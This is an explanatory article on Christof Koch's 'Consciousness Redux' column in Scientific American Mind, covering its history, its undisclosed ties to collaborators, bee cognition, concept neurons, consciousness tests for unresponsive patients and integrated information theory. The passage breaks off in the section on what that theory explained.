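# Christof Koch's "Consciousness Redux" column in Scientific American Mind

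## The column, its author and its way of writing

The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote "Consciousness Redux", a column on the science of consciousness, from 2008 to 2016 for *Scientific American Mind*, a popular magazine about psychology and the brain. Each instalment filled two to four pages and usually dealt with one recent experiment, theory or book. Koch asked whether bees, babies, brain-damaged patients and computers have experiences. His views changed considerably, most of all on panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is a basic feature found throughout the physical world. He denied arguing for it in the second instalment, but in 2014 he devoted a column to it and found lessons in it.

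### The magazine, the dates and the titles

In the early 2000s, the staff of *Scientific American* noticed that readers quickly bought any issue featuring the brain. They published a separate test issue on the brain in early 2004, and newsstands sold nearly every copy. By the end of that year, *Scientific American Mind* was a regular magazine, published every two months. It lasted in print until May/June 2017, when the editor, Claudia Wallis, announced the last regular print edition in Scientific American's *Treating Pain, the Bonds of Laughter and Restoring Mobility*. A digital edition followed.

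Koch wrote for the magazine before he had a column there. Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, his 2007 report on experiments in which people wager money on what they think they saw, is similar to the column in length and style but doesn't carry its name. The name appears in October 2008, on a piece now online as Scientific American's *How Unconscious Mechanisms Affect Thought*. In that piece Koch explains what each "Consciousness Redux" essay will do, so it is almost certainly the first.

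The column's end date is less clear. The latest piece known to carry its name in print is Koch's *Sleeping While Awake*, in the November/December 2016 issue. Koch had two more pieces in the magazine in 2017. *The Footprints of Consciousness* is a long feature. *Contacting Stranded Minds* starts on page 20 of the last print issue, about where the column usually appeared, and follows the column's format, including the reading list, but its online record lacks the column's name. Counting it would make the end date six months later.

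Koch wrote about 45 "Consciousness Redux" columns. This is an estimate because Scientific American's author pages list columns, features and online extras together without labeling them. It is consistent with the roughly fifty issues Scientific American Mind published during the column's run.

Anyone looking for a particular instalment also has to cope with the website's habit of retitling them:

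| Issue | Title in print | Title online |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Rendering the Visible Invisible | How Unconscious Mechanisms Affect Thought |
| December 2008/January 2009 | What Is It Like to Be a Bee? | Exploring Consciousness through the Study of Bees |
| November/December 2010 | Dream States | Dream States: A Peek into Consciousness |
| 2014 | Ubiquitous Minds | Is Consciousness Universal? |
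| November 2015 | Do Androids Dream? | Teaching Machines to See (probable match) |
| 2016 | To Sleep with Half a Brain | Sleeping with Half a Brain |

The match between the print and online titles for 2015 is an inference from date and subject, because the contents list that Scientific American Mind (2015) sent to subscribers has only the print title.

Koch's feature articles for *Scientific American* itself are easy to mistake for columns because some cover the same subjects. The column "New Technique Seeks to Measure Consciousness" is about the consciousness meter, a device that estimates whether a person is conscious from the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. "How to Make a Consciousness Meter" is a later feature about the same idea. "What Is Consciousness?" (2018) is also a feature, as are the articles on conscious machines and chatbots that *Scientific American* lists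 with later dates.

### Koch and the neural correlates of consciousness

Koch, a German-American born in Kansas City in 1956, trained in Tübingen and came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) as an assistant professor in the late 1980s. There he began talking regularly with Francis Crick, who had discovered the double helix of DNA with James Watson in 1953 and had since moved to California and taken up neuroscience. Koch and Crick, who was forty years older, worked together for sixteen years and produced two dozen papers and essays and two books. Koch recalls in *The Footprints of Consciousness* that graduate students at first rolled their eyes at the topic of consciousness, and that an interest in it was unwise for a professor without tenure.

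Koch and Crick decided to set aside the philosophical debate and look for what Koch calls, in Scientific American's *What Is Consciousness*, the physical footprints of consciousness. They wanted to find the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a particular conscious experience, such as seeing a face or feeling a toothache. The definition specifies the smallest set because otherwise the whole brain would qualify. Koch says that he and Crick really wanted to find the neurons and circuits that cause an experience, but chose the weaker word "correlates" out of caution.

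Face perception shows how the search works. The fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to other objects in both hemispheres. Researchers at Stanford University passed current through this region in ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes in place for medical reasons. When the current was on the right, patients reported faces or saw the face in front of them change; one said his neurologist's nose had sagged and gone to the left. When it was on the left, they mostly reported no such effects, or only simple ones such as twinkling lights. People who lose the right-hand region also become unable to recognise faces. On this evidence, rather than correlation alone, Koch takes the right side as the best candidate for a correlate of seeing a face and treats activity on the left as something that merely accompanies it.

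Koch also uses missing brain structures as evidence. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has one type of neuron that outnumbers all the neurons of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) by four to one. Yet a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum could talk about her daily experiences and her life with her daughter. Evidently, having a great many neurons is not enough for consciousness.

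In the review *Neural correlates of consciousness*, Koch and three co-authors (Koch, 2016) placed these correlates mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, and assigned monitoring and reporting to the network linking the frontal and parietal lobes. One of Koch's columns discusses another neuroscientist's rival account, in which consciousness arises when information is broadcast throughout the brain. Koch had also bet the philosopher David Chalmers that the correlates would be known within 25 years. He told WYSO listeners (WYSO, 2023) that he had conceded on stage and handed over six bottles of wine.

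Koch was a Caltech professor when the column began. By 2012 he was also chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded, and by 2016 he was its president as well. He is still an investigator there.

### What the word covers, and what the column covered

Koch uses "consciousness" to mean having any subjective experience at all. The first column's examples include the sounds and sights of life, pain, pleasure, anger and the nagging suspicion that one is in the wrong job. He contrasts this with a sleepwalker in a dreamless sleep who acts, speaks and has babies without feeling anything. In the column, "sentience" and "experience" mean the same thing as "consciousness". A decade later, *What Is Consciousness* (Koch, 2018) gave a shorter definition: "Consciousness is everything you experience."

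Koch deliberately keeps this definition minimal. It does not require self-awareness. In the bee column, Scientific American Mind (2008), he insists that most of the stream of consciousness is raw sensation with little introspection. Nor does it require behaviour or wakefulness, since dreams count. Such a broad definition leaves many candidates to consider. In his first column Koch asks about foetuses, patients in a vegetative state, whales, mice, bees, flies and the reader's iPhone, and he spent much of the next eight years working through that list. The drawback is that no behaviour settles whether something is conscious, because an animal or a machine might do clever things and feel nothing.

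In *my books and papers*, Koch describes each essay as a comment on a recent experimental or theoretical development that bears on the neuronal roots of the mind, and says that most have "a decided neurobiological point-of-view". Most of the titles fit this description. Recurring subjects include sleep and dreams, infants (one column concerns a possible brain signature of consciousness at five months) and free will (in another, neurosurgeons evoke an intention to act during an operation). There are also columns on anaesthesia, on the finding that the psychedelic psilocybin reduces brain activity, on gene therapy for colour-blind monkeys and on parasites that alter their host's behaviour. Some columns hardly fit the description, such as an imagined conversation between two natural philosophers, a visit to the Dalai Lama and several pieces built around books. The mix of subjects changed in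 the later columns; of the dozen or so from 2015 and 2016, four are about artificial intelligence and three about sleep.

### How an instalment is built

Koch likes to open his columns with something from outside the laboratory. The column on bees begins with his roped fall from a sea cliff at Malibu, which left him with a bloody hand and a bruised rib. *Dream States* (Koch, 2010) starts with the scene in the film *Inception* in which Paris folds over on itself. In *Contacting Stranded Minds*, he asks the reader to imagine being an astronaut adrift with a radio that receives but cannot send, and a 2015 column on machine intelligence begins with a science-fiction story by Fredric Brown. The better openings are part of the argument. While Koch is climbing, his inner critic goes silent and he is aware only of rock, fingers and height, which is his evidence that a mind can be fully conscious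 with almost no self-reflection. This makes it easier to take seriously, a few paragraphs later, the idea that a bee could be conscious.

The column then describes one or two experiments, and this is its best part. *Sleeping While Awake* is about whether parts of a brain can fall asleep while the animal stays awake. Koch first explains that deep sleep is marked by neurons all over the cortex falling silent together for 300 to 400 milliseconds at a time. Chiara Cirelli and Giulio Tononi, sleep researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, put fine wires into the motor cortex of eleven rats and kept the animals up for four hours past their bedtime by giving them toys and tapping on the cage. The rats looked awake, but groups of their neurons began to fall silent as in deep sleep, more often as the hours went by. Recordings from a second set of wires, in the parietal cortex, showed that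 the two areas sometimes went silent together and sometimes separately.

To test whether such gaps do harm, the researchers trained rats to reach through a slot for a sugar pellet. They found that a single silent period in the motor cortex just before the reach cut the odds of success by more than a third. Gaps in the parietal cortex, which the task does not engage, had no such effect. Koch suggests that brief whole-brain lapses in tired drivers happen when these local gaps spread and synchronise, and he says plainly that this is an extrapolation.

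Koch can be just as careful with numbers that weaken the story he is telling. *Contacting Stranded Minds* describes the work of the British neuroscientist Adrian Owen, who asked unresponsive patients in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. The two tasks raise activity in different areas, so the scan shows whether a patient is following the instruction. Five of the 54 patients did so, including four of the 23 diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Koch infers from these four patients that perhaps 20 percent of such diagnoses are wrong, but the sample is small for that estimate. He also reports that only one of the 31 patients already known to be minimally conscious passed. Failing the test is therefore very weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. Koch also notes that an editorial published with the study warned against inferring a normal inner life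 from a positive scan.

The last part of an instalment usually turns to philosophy. In the final section of *Dream States*, Koch argues that dreams show the brain alone is sufficient for consciousness, since a dreamer lies still in the dark, cut off from the world. Dreams do support the claim that experience can continue for a while without sensory input or movement, but they don't show that a brain that never had a body or a world would experience anything, because every dreamer has had both. Koch closes by looking ahead to a time when researchers can read the content of a dream from the brain and so make progress on the old questions of why people dream and what dreams mean. Instalments end with a reading list of two or three items, mostly journal papers, so that readers can check Koch's account against the originals.

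The column's factual claims are sometimes worth checking. *Dream States* says that sleep researchers measure brain activity by electrocardiography, which records the heart. *Sleeping While Awake* attributes a need for daily sleep to "all multicellular creatures", which would include plants.

### Writing about his own circle

Koch's choice of whose work to report matters more than slips like these. The first column is largely about continuous flash suppression, a technique for hiding a picture from a person who is looking straight at it. One eye is shown a faint image, such as an angry face, while the other is shown a rapidly changing pattern of coloured rectangles. The viewer sees only the rectangles, often for minutes. Koch credits the invention to Naotsugu Tsuchiya, a young neurobiologist at Caltech who had just won a prize for his research, and then describes an experiment at the University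 of Minnesota that used it. Volunteers could not say on which side of the screen a nude photograph was hidden, but it still drew their attention, in a pattern that depended on their sex and sexual orientation. Koch does not mention in the essay that he helped to develop the technique, although the reading list includes the 2005 paper under the names N. Tsuchiya and C. Koch.

Koch does the same with Tononi. *Sleeping While Awake* introduces him as a scientist who studies sleep and consciousness in Wisconsin. Koch discloses that they know each other, through a photograph of himself in Tononi and Cirelli's laboratory with a net of sensors on his head, but he does not tell readers that he and Tononi had published the review on neural correlates together that May. Melanie Boly, whom Koch names in *Contacting Stranded Minds* as one of Owen's main collaborators, also co-wrote that review. Another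 column, on patients who learn to control single neurons, describes an experiment in which Koch took part.

Some of this is hard to avoid. The field was small, Koch had helped to found it, and a columnist who works in a laboratory will know most about the work closest to his own. The Minnesota and Wisconsin experiments are also interesting in their own right. Still, a disclosure would have taken only a sentence, and the magazine's editors were not well placed to insist on one because Koch sat on its board of advisers (listed in his 2016 byline).

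The omission matters most for integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's theory that consciousness is identical to the integrated information in a physical system. Koch initially opposed such ideas. In Scientific American's *Christof Koch on Free Will*, the science writer John Horgan recalls Koch telling Chalmers at a 1994 conference that an information-based theory of consciousness was untestable and therefore useless, and that one might as well bring in the Holy Ghost. In his 2008 column on bees, Koch wrote that no accepted theory of consciousness existed. When he introduced IIT to his readers in 2009, he warned that it "could be completely wrong". By 2012 he was telling Horgan that only an information-theoretical account was rich and powerful enough to answer questions about newborns, bees and the internet, and in 2014 he called IIT "a gigantic step".

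Koch may simply have been persuaded, and people who come to believe in a theory tend to end up working with its author. But the column's later verdicts came from a collaborator, and readers needed to know that to decide how much weight to give them.

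## Animal minds and brain-computer interfaces

Bees and completely paralysed patients cannot report experiences, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour or brain activity. Koch used both approaches in the column, beginning with behaviour in the second instalment.

### Bees in a maze

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bee?", now online as Scientific American's *Exploring Consciousness through the Study of Bees*, Koch challenges the old view that insects are simple creatures running fixed routines. His main evidence comes from Martin Giurfa, Shaowu Zhang and Mandyam Srinivasan, who trained free-flying honeybees to find sugar water in mazes. Some bees learned to follow a trail of coloured marks, and could then do so in a maze they had never entered. Others learned to turn right at blue and left at green. Zhang (2006) reports in *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee* that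 in mazes with no marks, bees could learn the route only if the researchers taught it to them box by box.

The central experiment tests memory and abstraction together. A bee flies into a Y-shaped maze and passes a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc. Further in, it chooses between a blue arm and a yellow one, and finds sugar only in the arm that matches the sample. The sample changes between visits and the rewarded side varies at random, so the bee has to remember the sample and can't rely on always choosing blue or always turning left. Other bees learn the opposite rule and have to choose the arm that differs from the sample.

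After 60 training trials with blue and yellow, the researchers showed the bees vertical and horizontal black-and-white gratings for the first time. The bees chose the grating that matched the sample. Bees trained on gratings did the same with colours, and bees trained on odours also applied the rule to colours. Zhang reports that laboratories in Canberra and Berlin ran the experiments at the same time and got the same results.

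In *same difference*, Lee (2001) reports significance levels from the original *Nature* paper of p < 0.0001 for matching colours and p < 0.0005 for the transfer to patterns. Bees choosing at random would do this well in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts at the first task and one in 2,000 at the second. These figures don't measure how often the bees chose correctly. Bees can apply an abstract rule, but they make many mistakes. In a related experiment that Zhang describes, bees had to match the first of two patterns they had passed. They chose correctly 73 percent of the time with familiar patterns and about 65 percent with new ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

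Sceptics suggested that the bees were only showing flower constancy, their habit of staying with one kind of flower while it rewards them. Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, replies that this habit depends on reward, but the sample at the entrance never carries one. Flower constancy also can't explain how bees learn to choose the stimulus that differs from the sample. This seems right, and the bees probably did learn the rule.

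Koch notes that conscious processing accompanies holding a phone number in mind for a few seconds in people, and that bees can evidently hold something in mind too (for about five seconds, according to Giurfa). But he writes that the experiments "do not tell us that bees are conscious", only that there is "no principled reason at this point to reject this assertion". He asks readers to remain agnostic and adds that he is not arguing for panpsychism.

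The experiments support this by removing one common reason for denying that bees have experiences, which is that insects are mere reflex machines. But they don't give a reason to think that bees do have experiences, because there was no accepted theory connecting rule learning with feeling. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) modelled the mushroom bodies, the structures in the bee's brain that combine the senses and store memories. The model learned sameness and difference about as well as real bees do, without any equivalent of the top-down control that researchers had thought the task required. If such a small network can learn the rule, learning it is poor evidence of experience.

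Bees may also solve some "concept" tasks in a simpler way than the experimenters intended. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography*, filmed bees on a spatial-relations task and found that the bees could reduce it to simple discrimination by inspecting the parts of a pattern one after another in a fixed flight routine. Koch's column describes a different task, but the same caution applies to any clever behaviour.

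Koch was at first agnostic, but as president of the Allen Institute he told Nautilus, "I do believe it feels like something to be a honey bee." His reason was that bees have all the complicated components of a human brain in a smaller package.

### From dogs to earthworms

By then Koch had made a broader case for animal consciousness in his January 2014 column, *Is Consciousness Universal?*, which starts with his Bernese mountain dog, Ruby. When Ruby yelps, limps, gnaws at her paw and comes to him for help, Koch infers that she is in pain, because he behaves in much the same way when he is hurt. Injured dogs, like injured people, also have a faster heartbeat, higher blood pressure and stress hormones in their blood.

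Koch extends the reasoning to other species. Bees can recognise particular faces from photographs, and other animals recognise themselves, lie and cheat. Charles Darwin spent decades watching earthworms to learn how far they "acted consciously", and concluded that no absolute threshold separates the mental powers of lower and higher animals. Koch finds no threshold in the anatomy either. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, and only an expert with a microscope can tell a grain-sized piece of mouse cortex from a human one. He also rejects language as the dividing line, because babies don't have it and some people lose it through brain damage.

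In 2014 Koch concluded that "until proved otherwise" many multicellular organisms, perhaps all of them, feel pain and pleasure, and that even a worm may have the vaguest sense of being alive. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies experience to a worm, a much stronger position than in his 2008 column on bees, where he asked readers to suspend judgement.

Koch's argument is strong for dogs but weaker for animals less like humans. Dogs share our behaviour, physiology and kind of cortex. Bees share some of the behaviour but have no cortex, and worms share much less. "Multicellular organisms" also includes plants and sponges, which have no neurons, so Koch's points about nervous systems don't apply to them. Even for dogs, the physiological evidence is weaker than he suggests. Heart rate and blood pressure can also rise when a surgeon cuts an anaesthetised patient, so these changes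 show that the body is reacting to injury, but not whether anyone feels it. Gradual change in anatomy doesn't rule out a threshold either, just as water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature.

### The objection from blindsight

Koch's 2014 argument relies on the idea that the learned, flexible behaviour of animals would count as a sign of consciousness in a person. Blindsight is a problem for this idea. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, say that they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field. Yet when an experimenter tells them to guess, they can point to objects there, distinguish directions of motion and wavelengths of light, and avoid obstacles. A bee that steers around a branch and lands on the right flower might likewise have no visual experience.

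In *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness* (January 2026), Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka answer part of this objection. They point out that patients with blindsight tend to do badly when they have to use what they "see" flexibly, combine it with another sense or apply it in a new situation. Bees are good at these things. They can learn abstract relations, group visual elements according to context, and recognise by touch an object they have only seen, or the reverse.

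Bees are not much like blindsight patients, but that doesn't show that bees see consciously. Blindsight is the vision that remains when injury disables the main visual pathway of a primate brain. An intact insect brain could be far more flexible than that and still lack conscious experience. Part of the comparison also rests on two untested predictions by Tamietto and colleagues. They expect blindsight patients to fail at matching groups of objects by number, which bees can do. They also expect bees to tell apart Efron figures, shapes that differ in proportions but not in the orientation of their lines, which blindsight patients can't do.

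Better evidence would come from experiments that separate seeing from merely responding. In monkeys with damage to the visual cortex, researchers have done this by adding a response that means "no light". The monkeys can locate a light in their blind field and still classify it as absent. Tamietto and colleagues propose adapting several such methods for free-flying bees:

- An opt-out test would let a bee decline a difficult choice, as rodents and primates can when they are unsure.
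- In a wagering test, a bee would in effect bet a larger or smaller reward on its choice being right. Koch had described the human version of this method for the magazine in 2007.
- A cueing test would use a finding from humans and monkeys. When a cue appears on the opposite side from the target that follows, it speeds up the response if the subject consciously saw the cue and slows it down otherwise.

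If a bee's confidence did not track its accuracy, as happens in blindsight, that would be the closest thing yet to a sign of visual awareness in an insect. It would still not be proof, because a confidence signal might be unconscious.

As of 2026, the question is open, although researchers take it much more seriously than they did when Koch wrote about bees. In 2024 Koch and Chittka were among the first to sign the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which states that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in insects. Researchers have also documented more abilities in bees. In *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (2025), Giurfa reviews experiments in which bees treated an empty display as less than one, and learned to add or subtract one item depending on the colour of a sample. These results are similar to the ones Koch used in his column and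 have the same limitation.

### Neurons for Marilyn Monroe

Researchers can compare a person's brain activity with what that person reports, but recording single neurons requires wires inside the skull. "Being John Malkovich", the March 2011 column, begins with the medical reason for putting them there. When drugs fail to control epilepsy and scans don't show where the seizures start, a neurosurgeon may insert a dozen or so electrodes deep into the brain and leave them in for about a week, until a seizure reveals its source. The column also explains how Itzhak Fried, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues hollowed out the electrodes and ran fine wires through them to pick up the firing of just 10 to 50 neurons.

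While the patients waited for their seizures, members of Koch's laboratory showed them about 100 pictures of familiar people, animals, buildings and objects. Usually no neurons responded, but a few in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that turns perceptions into memories, were selective. One fired for seven very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for no other blonde woman or actress in the set. Others responded to Mother Teresa or to the Pythagorean theorem. Koch calls these concept cells because they fire for one person, place or idea whether the patient sees a picture or hears the name. He thinks the brain creates them through repeated encounters, so that you have cells for your family and your laptop but not for a barista you have met once.

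Neurons and concepts don't match one to one. Koch says that each idea probably has thousands of such cells. A hundred pictures are a small sample of everything a person knows, so a neuron that responds to one of them may well respond to many things outside the set. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and didn't fire for pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, so the concept it represented may have been closer to the television show than to the actress.

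Moran Cerf, a graduate student in the laboratory, then connected such cells to a screen. In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010), Cerf and colleagues showed patients two superimposed pictures and asked them to make one clearer by thinking about it. Cerf had interviewed each of the 12 patients about their interests, assembled about 100 pictures to match, and chosen four that each made a different neuron fire, according to Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought*. In Koch's example, one cell responded to the actor Josh Brolin and another to Marilyn Monroe standing on a subway grating. Both pictures began at half strength. A computer then adjusted them every tenth of a second, so that if the Monroe cell fired more than the Brolin cell, Monroe became clearer and Brolin faded. A trial ended when only one picture remained or time ran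 out.

The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69 percent. The wrong picture won in 202 trials and the other 66 timed out, according to the *Nature* paper's figures as given in *An extension of the localist representation theory*. Many patients succeeded on their first attempt. Success depended heavily on the feedback, and fell below one third when the patients' neurons did not control the screen, Abbott reports in *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control*.

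The patients' thoughts were overriding what they saw. They sometimes recovered even when the wrong picture made up 90 percent of the image. Some said that they had focused their gaze on a detail of the picture they wanted, which probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation because in those cases there was almost nothing of that picture left to look at.

The computer could only compare a handful of pictures that Cerf had already matched to neurons, so the experiment doesn't amount to reading minds. *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* points to a related limit. The decoder used only four neurons, so better performance just means that the neuron for the target fired more or the others fired less. This reveals little about how a large population of cells represents a thought.

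When the patient decides to think of Monroe, the Monroe cell fires, but she has no idea how she did it. Koch asks whether she or her neurons are in control. He answers that the intention and the cells that carry it out belong to the same brain, and that events in the mind have parallels in the material brain. The experiment does support a close and very specific link, since one thought raised the activity of some cells and lowered that of others while most carried on as before. But it doesn't settle whether a thought is nothing but neural activity or a separate mind acts on the brain, because someone holding either view would expect this result. In the Caltech account, Koch says that the part of the brain storing the instruction reaches into the medial temporal lobe and excites the right cells there. That is plausible, but the wires were in the medial temporal lobe, so the experiment did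 not record the instruction at its source.

Koch also claims that a conscious memory of the Monroe scene "will be caused by" a coalition of perhaps hundreds or thousands of neurons, which goes beyond the evidence. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting new memories, but he could still see, talk and recognise people he had known before the operation. Concept cells may matter more for storing and retrieving what we experience than for experiencing it. Koch's own 2016 review placed the main correlates of consciousness elsewhere, at the back of the cortex. More recent work has also focused on memory. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that after 17 epilepsy patients learned a story made of pictures, concept cells became active again during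 sleep in a way that reflected the story's contents but not the order of its events.

### People who cannot respond

Unlike Cerf's patients, who could say what they were thinking about, patients in a vegetative state never respond in a way that looks intentional. They open their eyes, sleep and wake, and may groan or grimace. Koch writes that as many as 25,000 people live in this state for years in the United States alone. His March/April 2013 column, "A Consciousness Meter", describes a way to test such patients that does not require them to understand or do anything. Scientific American's online version is titled *New Technique Seeks to Measure Consciousness*.

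The test is based on IIT's idea that a conscious brain has to work as an integrated whole. Giulio Tononi and Marcello Massimini held a coil of wire against volunteers' heads and used it to send a magnetic pulse, which set off a brief electric current in the cortex underneath. Sixty-four electrodes on the scalp recorded the response. When the volunteers were awake, the activity travelled from the stimulated area to the other hemisphere and to the back of the brain, rising and falling for about a third of a second. In deep sleep, the first response was larger, but it died out quickly and stayed where it started. Anaesthesia had much the same effect. Koch compares the waking brain to a well-cast church bell, which goes on ringing after the clapper strikes, and the sleeping brain to a badly made one.

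Patients fell into the same two groups. Those in a vegetative state had a short, local response or none. Minimally conscious patients, who can sometimes follow an object with their eyes or obey a simple command, had a complex response like that of a healthy, awake person. The researchers also followed five patients who had just come out of a coma. Three recovered awareness, after their responses had become longer and more complex. Koch calls the results unambiguous and the method a "crude consciousness meter". That description of the method is fair, because the technique had so far depended on comparing the shapes of brain waves.

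Casali and colleagues (2013) turned the comparison into a number, the perturbational complexity index. A computer marks whether activity stands out from the background at each place on the cortex and each moment after the pulse, which gives a table of ones and zeros. It then compresses the table, much as a program zips a file, and a shorter result means a lower index. A response scores high only if it is both widespread and varied. If the activity stays in one place, the table is mostly zeros and compresses well. The table also compresses well if the whole cortex does the same thing at once, because the entries repeat.

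In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the threshold at 0.31. In 150 people whose state was not in doubt, some of them brain-injured but able to communicate, this value separated the conscious conditions (including dreaming) from the unconscious ones without error. They then tested 38 minimally conscious patients, of whom 36 scored above the threshold, and 43 patients in a vegetative state, of whom 9 did. A meter would matter most for those nine, and their scores are good evidence of consciousness, but no other test could confirm that they were conscious at the time.

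Adrian Owen's scanner test, described in *Contacting Stranded Minds*, requires more effort from the patient, but the doctor learns more when it works. Imagining tennis raises blood flow in an area that helps to plan movement, while imagining a walk through the house raises it in a deeper area that represents space. Owen's team used this difference as a code, with patients imagining tennis for yes and the house for no, each for 30 seconds. A young man whom doctors had considered vegetative for five years correctly answered that his father's name was Alexander, not Thomas, that he had brothers but no sisters, and that his last holiday had been in the United States. When the team asked whether he wanted to die, the scan showed no clear answer. Another patient, Scott, indicated that he was not in pain.

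These answers are stronger evidence than the imagery alone, because the word "tennis" might set off activity automatically, even in an unconscious brain. It is much harder to see how an unconscious brain could understand a question about a holiday, remember the answer and choose the matching code. But the method takes many minutes for each yes or no, and most patients can't do it.

The study in Koch's column had 54 patients. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues published a much larger one in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 353 patients at six centres. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 percent) showed brain activity that indicated they were following them, measured by scanner, scalp electrodes or both. That is close to Koch's guess of 20 percent, although Bodien's group also included some patients who were in a coma or minimally conscious. Only 38 percent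 of the patients who could obey commands at the bedside passed the brain test, so the true share with hidden awareness could be higher than a quarter.

Brain-computer interfaces have improved much faster for people who are paralysed but known to be conscious. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97 percent accuracy, and in 2025 they used it to produce a synthetic voice almost instantly, with intonation. The same year, a Stanford team decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy.

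## Integrated information, panpsychism and the internet

Brain scans can reveal hidden awareness in patients because researchers know from healthy volunteers what a conscious human brain does. Nobody has that baseline for a bee or a machine, and Koch came to think that only a theory could take its place. He chose Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which changed what he told readers about panpsychism.

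### From denial to defence

In the bee column of December 2008/January 2009, Koch wrote, "I am not arguing for pan-psychism, for the notion that anything is conscious." About seven months later, in Scientific American's *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness*, he introduced IIT and called it "a scientific version of panpsychism". By January 2014 he was calling a modified panpsychism "the single most elegant and parsimonious explanation" for the universe he found himself in.

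The first step was probably less sudden than it looks. The reading list of the 2009 column includes "Can Machines Be Conscious?", which Koch and Tononi published in June 2008, six months before the bee column. So Koch already knew IIT well when he told readers that no accepted theory existed, which was still true because few others had accepted IIT.

Koch also went back and forth on panpsychism. His most sweeping statement is in his 2012 book, *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*: "The entire cosmos is suffused with sentience." The philosopher John Searle attacked that line in The New York Review of Books, and in a joint reply Koch and Tononi wrote that they too objected to "certain kinds of panpsychism". Koch then praised panpsychism in his January 2014 column. Four months later, in the preprint *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) stressed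 that IIT, unlike panpsychism, leaves many things without experience. In the published version, Tononi and Koch (2015) call panpsychism beautiful but "singularly barren", because it offers no laws about how minds work.

### How to calculate Φ

Koch's 2009 column bases IIT on two observations about experience. The first is that experience is enormously varied. Every frame of every film ever made would look different to you, so each thing you see rules out a vast number of others. The second is that experience is unified. You can't choose to see only the left half of a scene, or to see it without its colours. According to IIT, a conscious system must therefore have many possible states and work as a single whole. Koch's laptop had only the first property. Its disk could store more than he would remember in his lifetime, but nothing in it connected the photographs of his daughter as a toddler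 with those of her as a teenager.

Φ is supposed to measure both properties at once. The column's text contains no calculations and refers readers to a box in the printed magazine for the mathematics. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008), which is on the column's reading list, defines the version of Φ that was current when Koch wrote. The definition is based on how much a system's present state reveals about its state a moment earlier, and how much of that information would be lost if the parts were on their own.

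Suppose two units, A and B, are each either on (1) or off (0), and each copies the other at every step. If the present state is unknown, all four past states (00, 01, 10 and 11) are equally likely. If the pair is now in state 10, the past state must have been 01. Narrowing four possibilities to one gives 2 bits of information.

The next step is to cut the units apart and treat whatever reaches each one from outside as random noise. A is on, but its state depends only on what B was doing, so it provides no information about A's own past, and the same is true of B. The parts provide 0 bits and the whole provides 2, so Φ is 2.

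If each unit copies its own state instead, the pair's present state still determines its past state, so the whole still provides 2 bits of information. But each unit's present state now also determines its own past state, which provides 1 bit per unit. The parts provide 2 bits in total, as much as the whole, so Φ is 0.

| | Units copy each other | Units copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | 10 | 10 |
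| Past state it implies | 01 | 10 |
| Information from the whole | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Information from the separate parts | 0 + 0 bits | 1 + 1 bits |
| Φ | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The general formula is Φ = Σ p log₂(p/q), where the sum runs over the possible past states, p is the probability of each state given the whole system, and q is its probability given only the separate parts. For the units that copy each other, the true past state has p = 1 and q = ¼, so Φ = log₂ 4 = 2. For the units that copy themselves, p and q are both 1, so Φ = log₂ 1 = 0.

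A larger system can be divided in many ways, and Φ is the value for the division that loses the least information after an adjustment for the sizes of the parts. Finding that division means comparing them all. A roundworm has 302 neurons, which can be split into two groups in more than 10⁹⁰ ways, so Koch warned that Φ for a worm could not be calculated even with all of Google's computers. The networks that Balduzzi and Tononi analysed had about a dozen units at most.

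Later versions of IIT define Φ differently. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) rebuilt it from axioms about experience and extended it to cover a system's possible futures as well as its pasts. The changes affect which systems count as conscious. Balduzzi and Tononi had found that a feed-forward network, in which signals never loop back, could achieve a high Φ, though inefficiently. Under the later definition, every part must affect the rest of the system and be affected by it, so such a network has a Φ of zero.

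### What the theory explained and what it left open

In 2009, Koch argued that IIT made sense of some puzzling facts about the brain. People can be conscious without a cerebellum, for instance, and Koch's explanation was that its regular, crystal-like wiring should give it a low Φ. In deep sleep, neurons fire about as much on average as in quiet wakefulness, yet people woken from it usually recall nothing. On Koch's account, the slow, synchronised waves stop cells from passing specific information to one another. Under anaesthesia, many cells in the sensory areas still respond to particular stimuli, but communication seems to break down across the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex.

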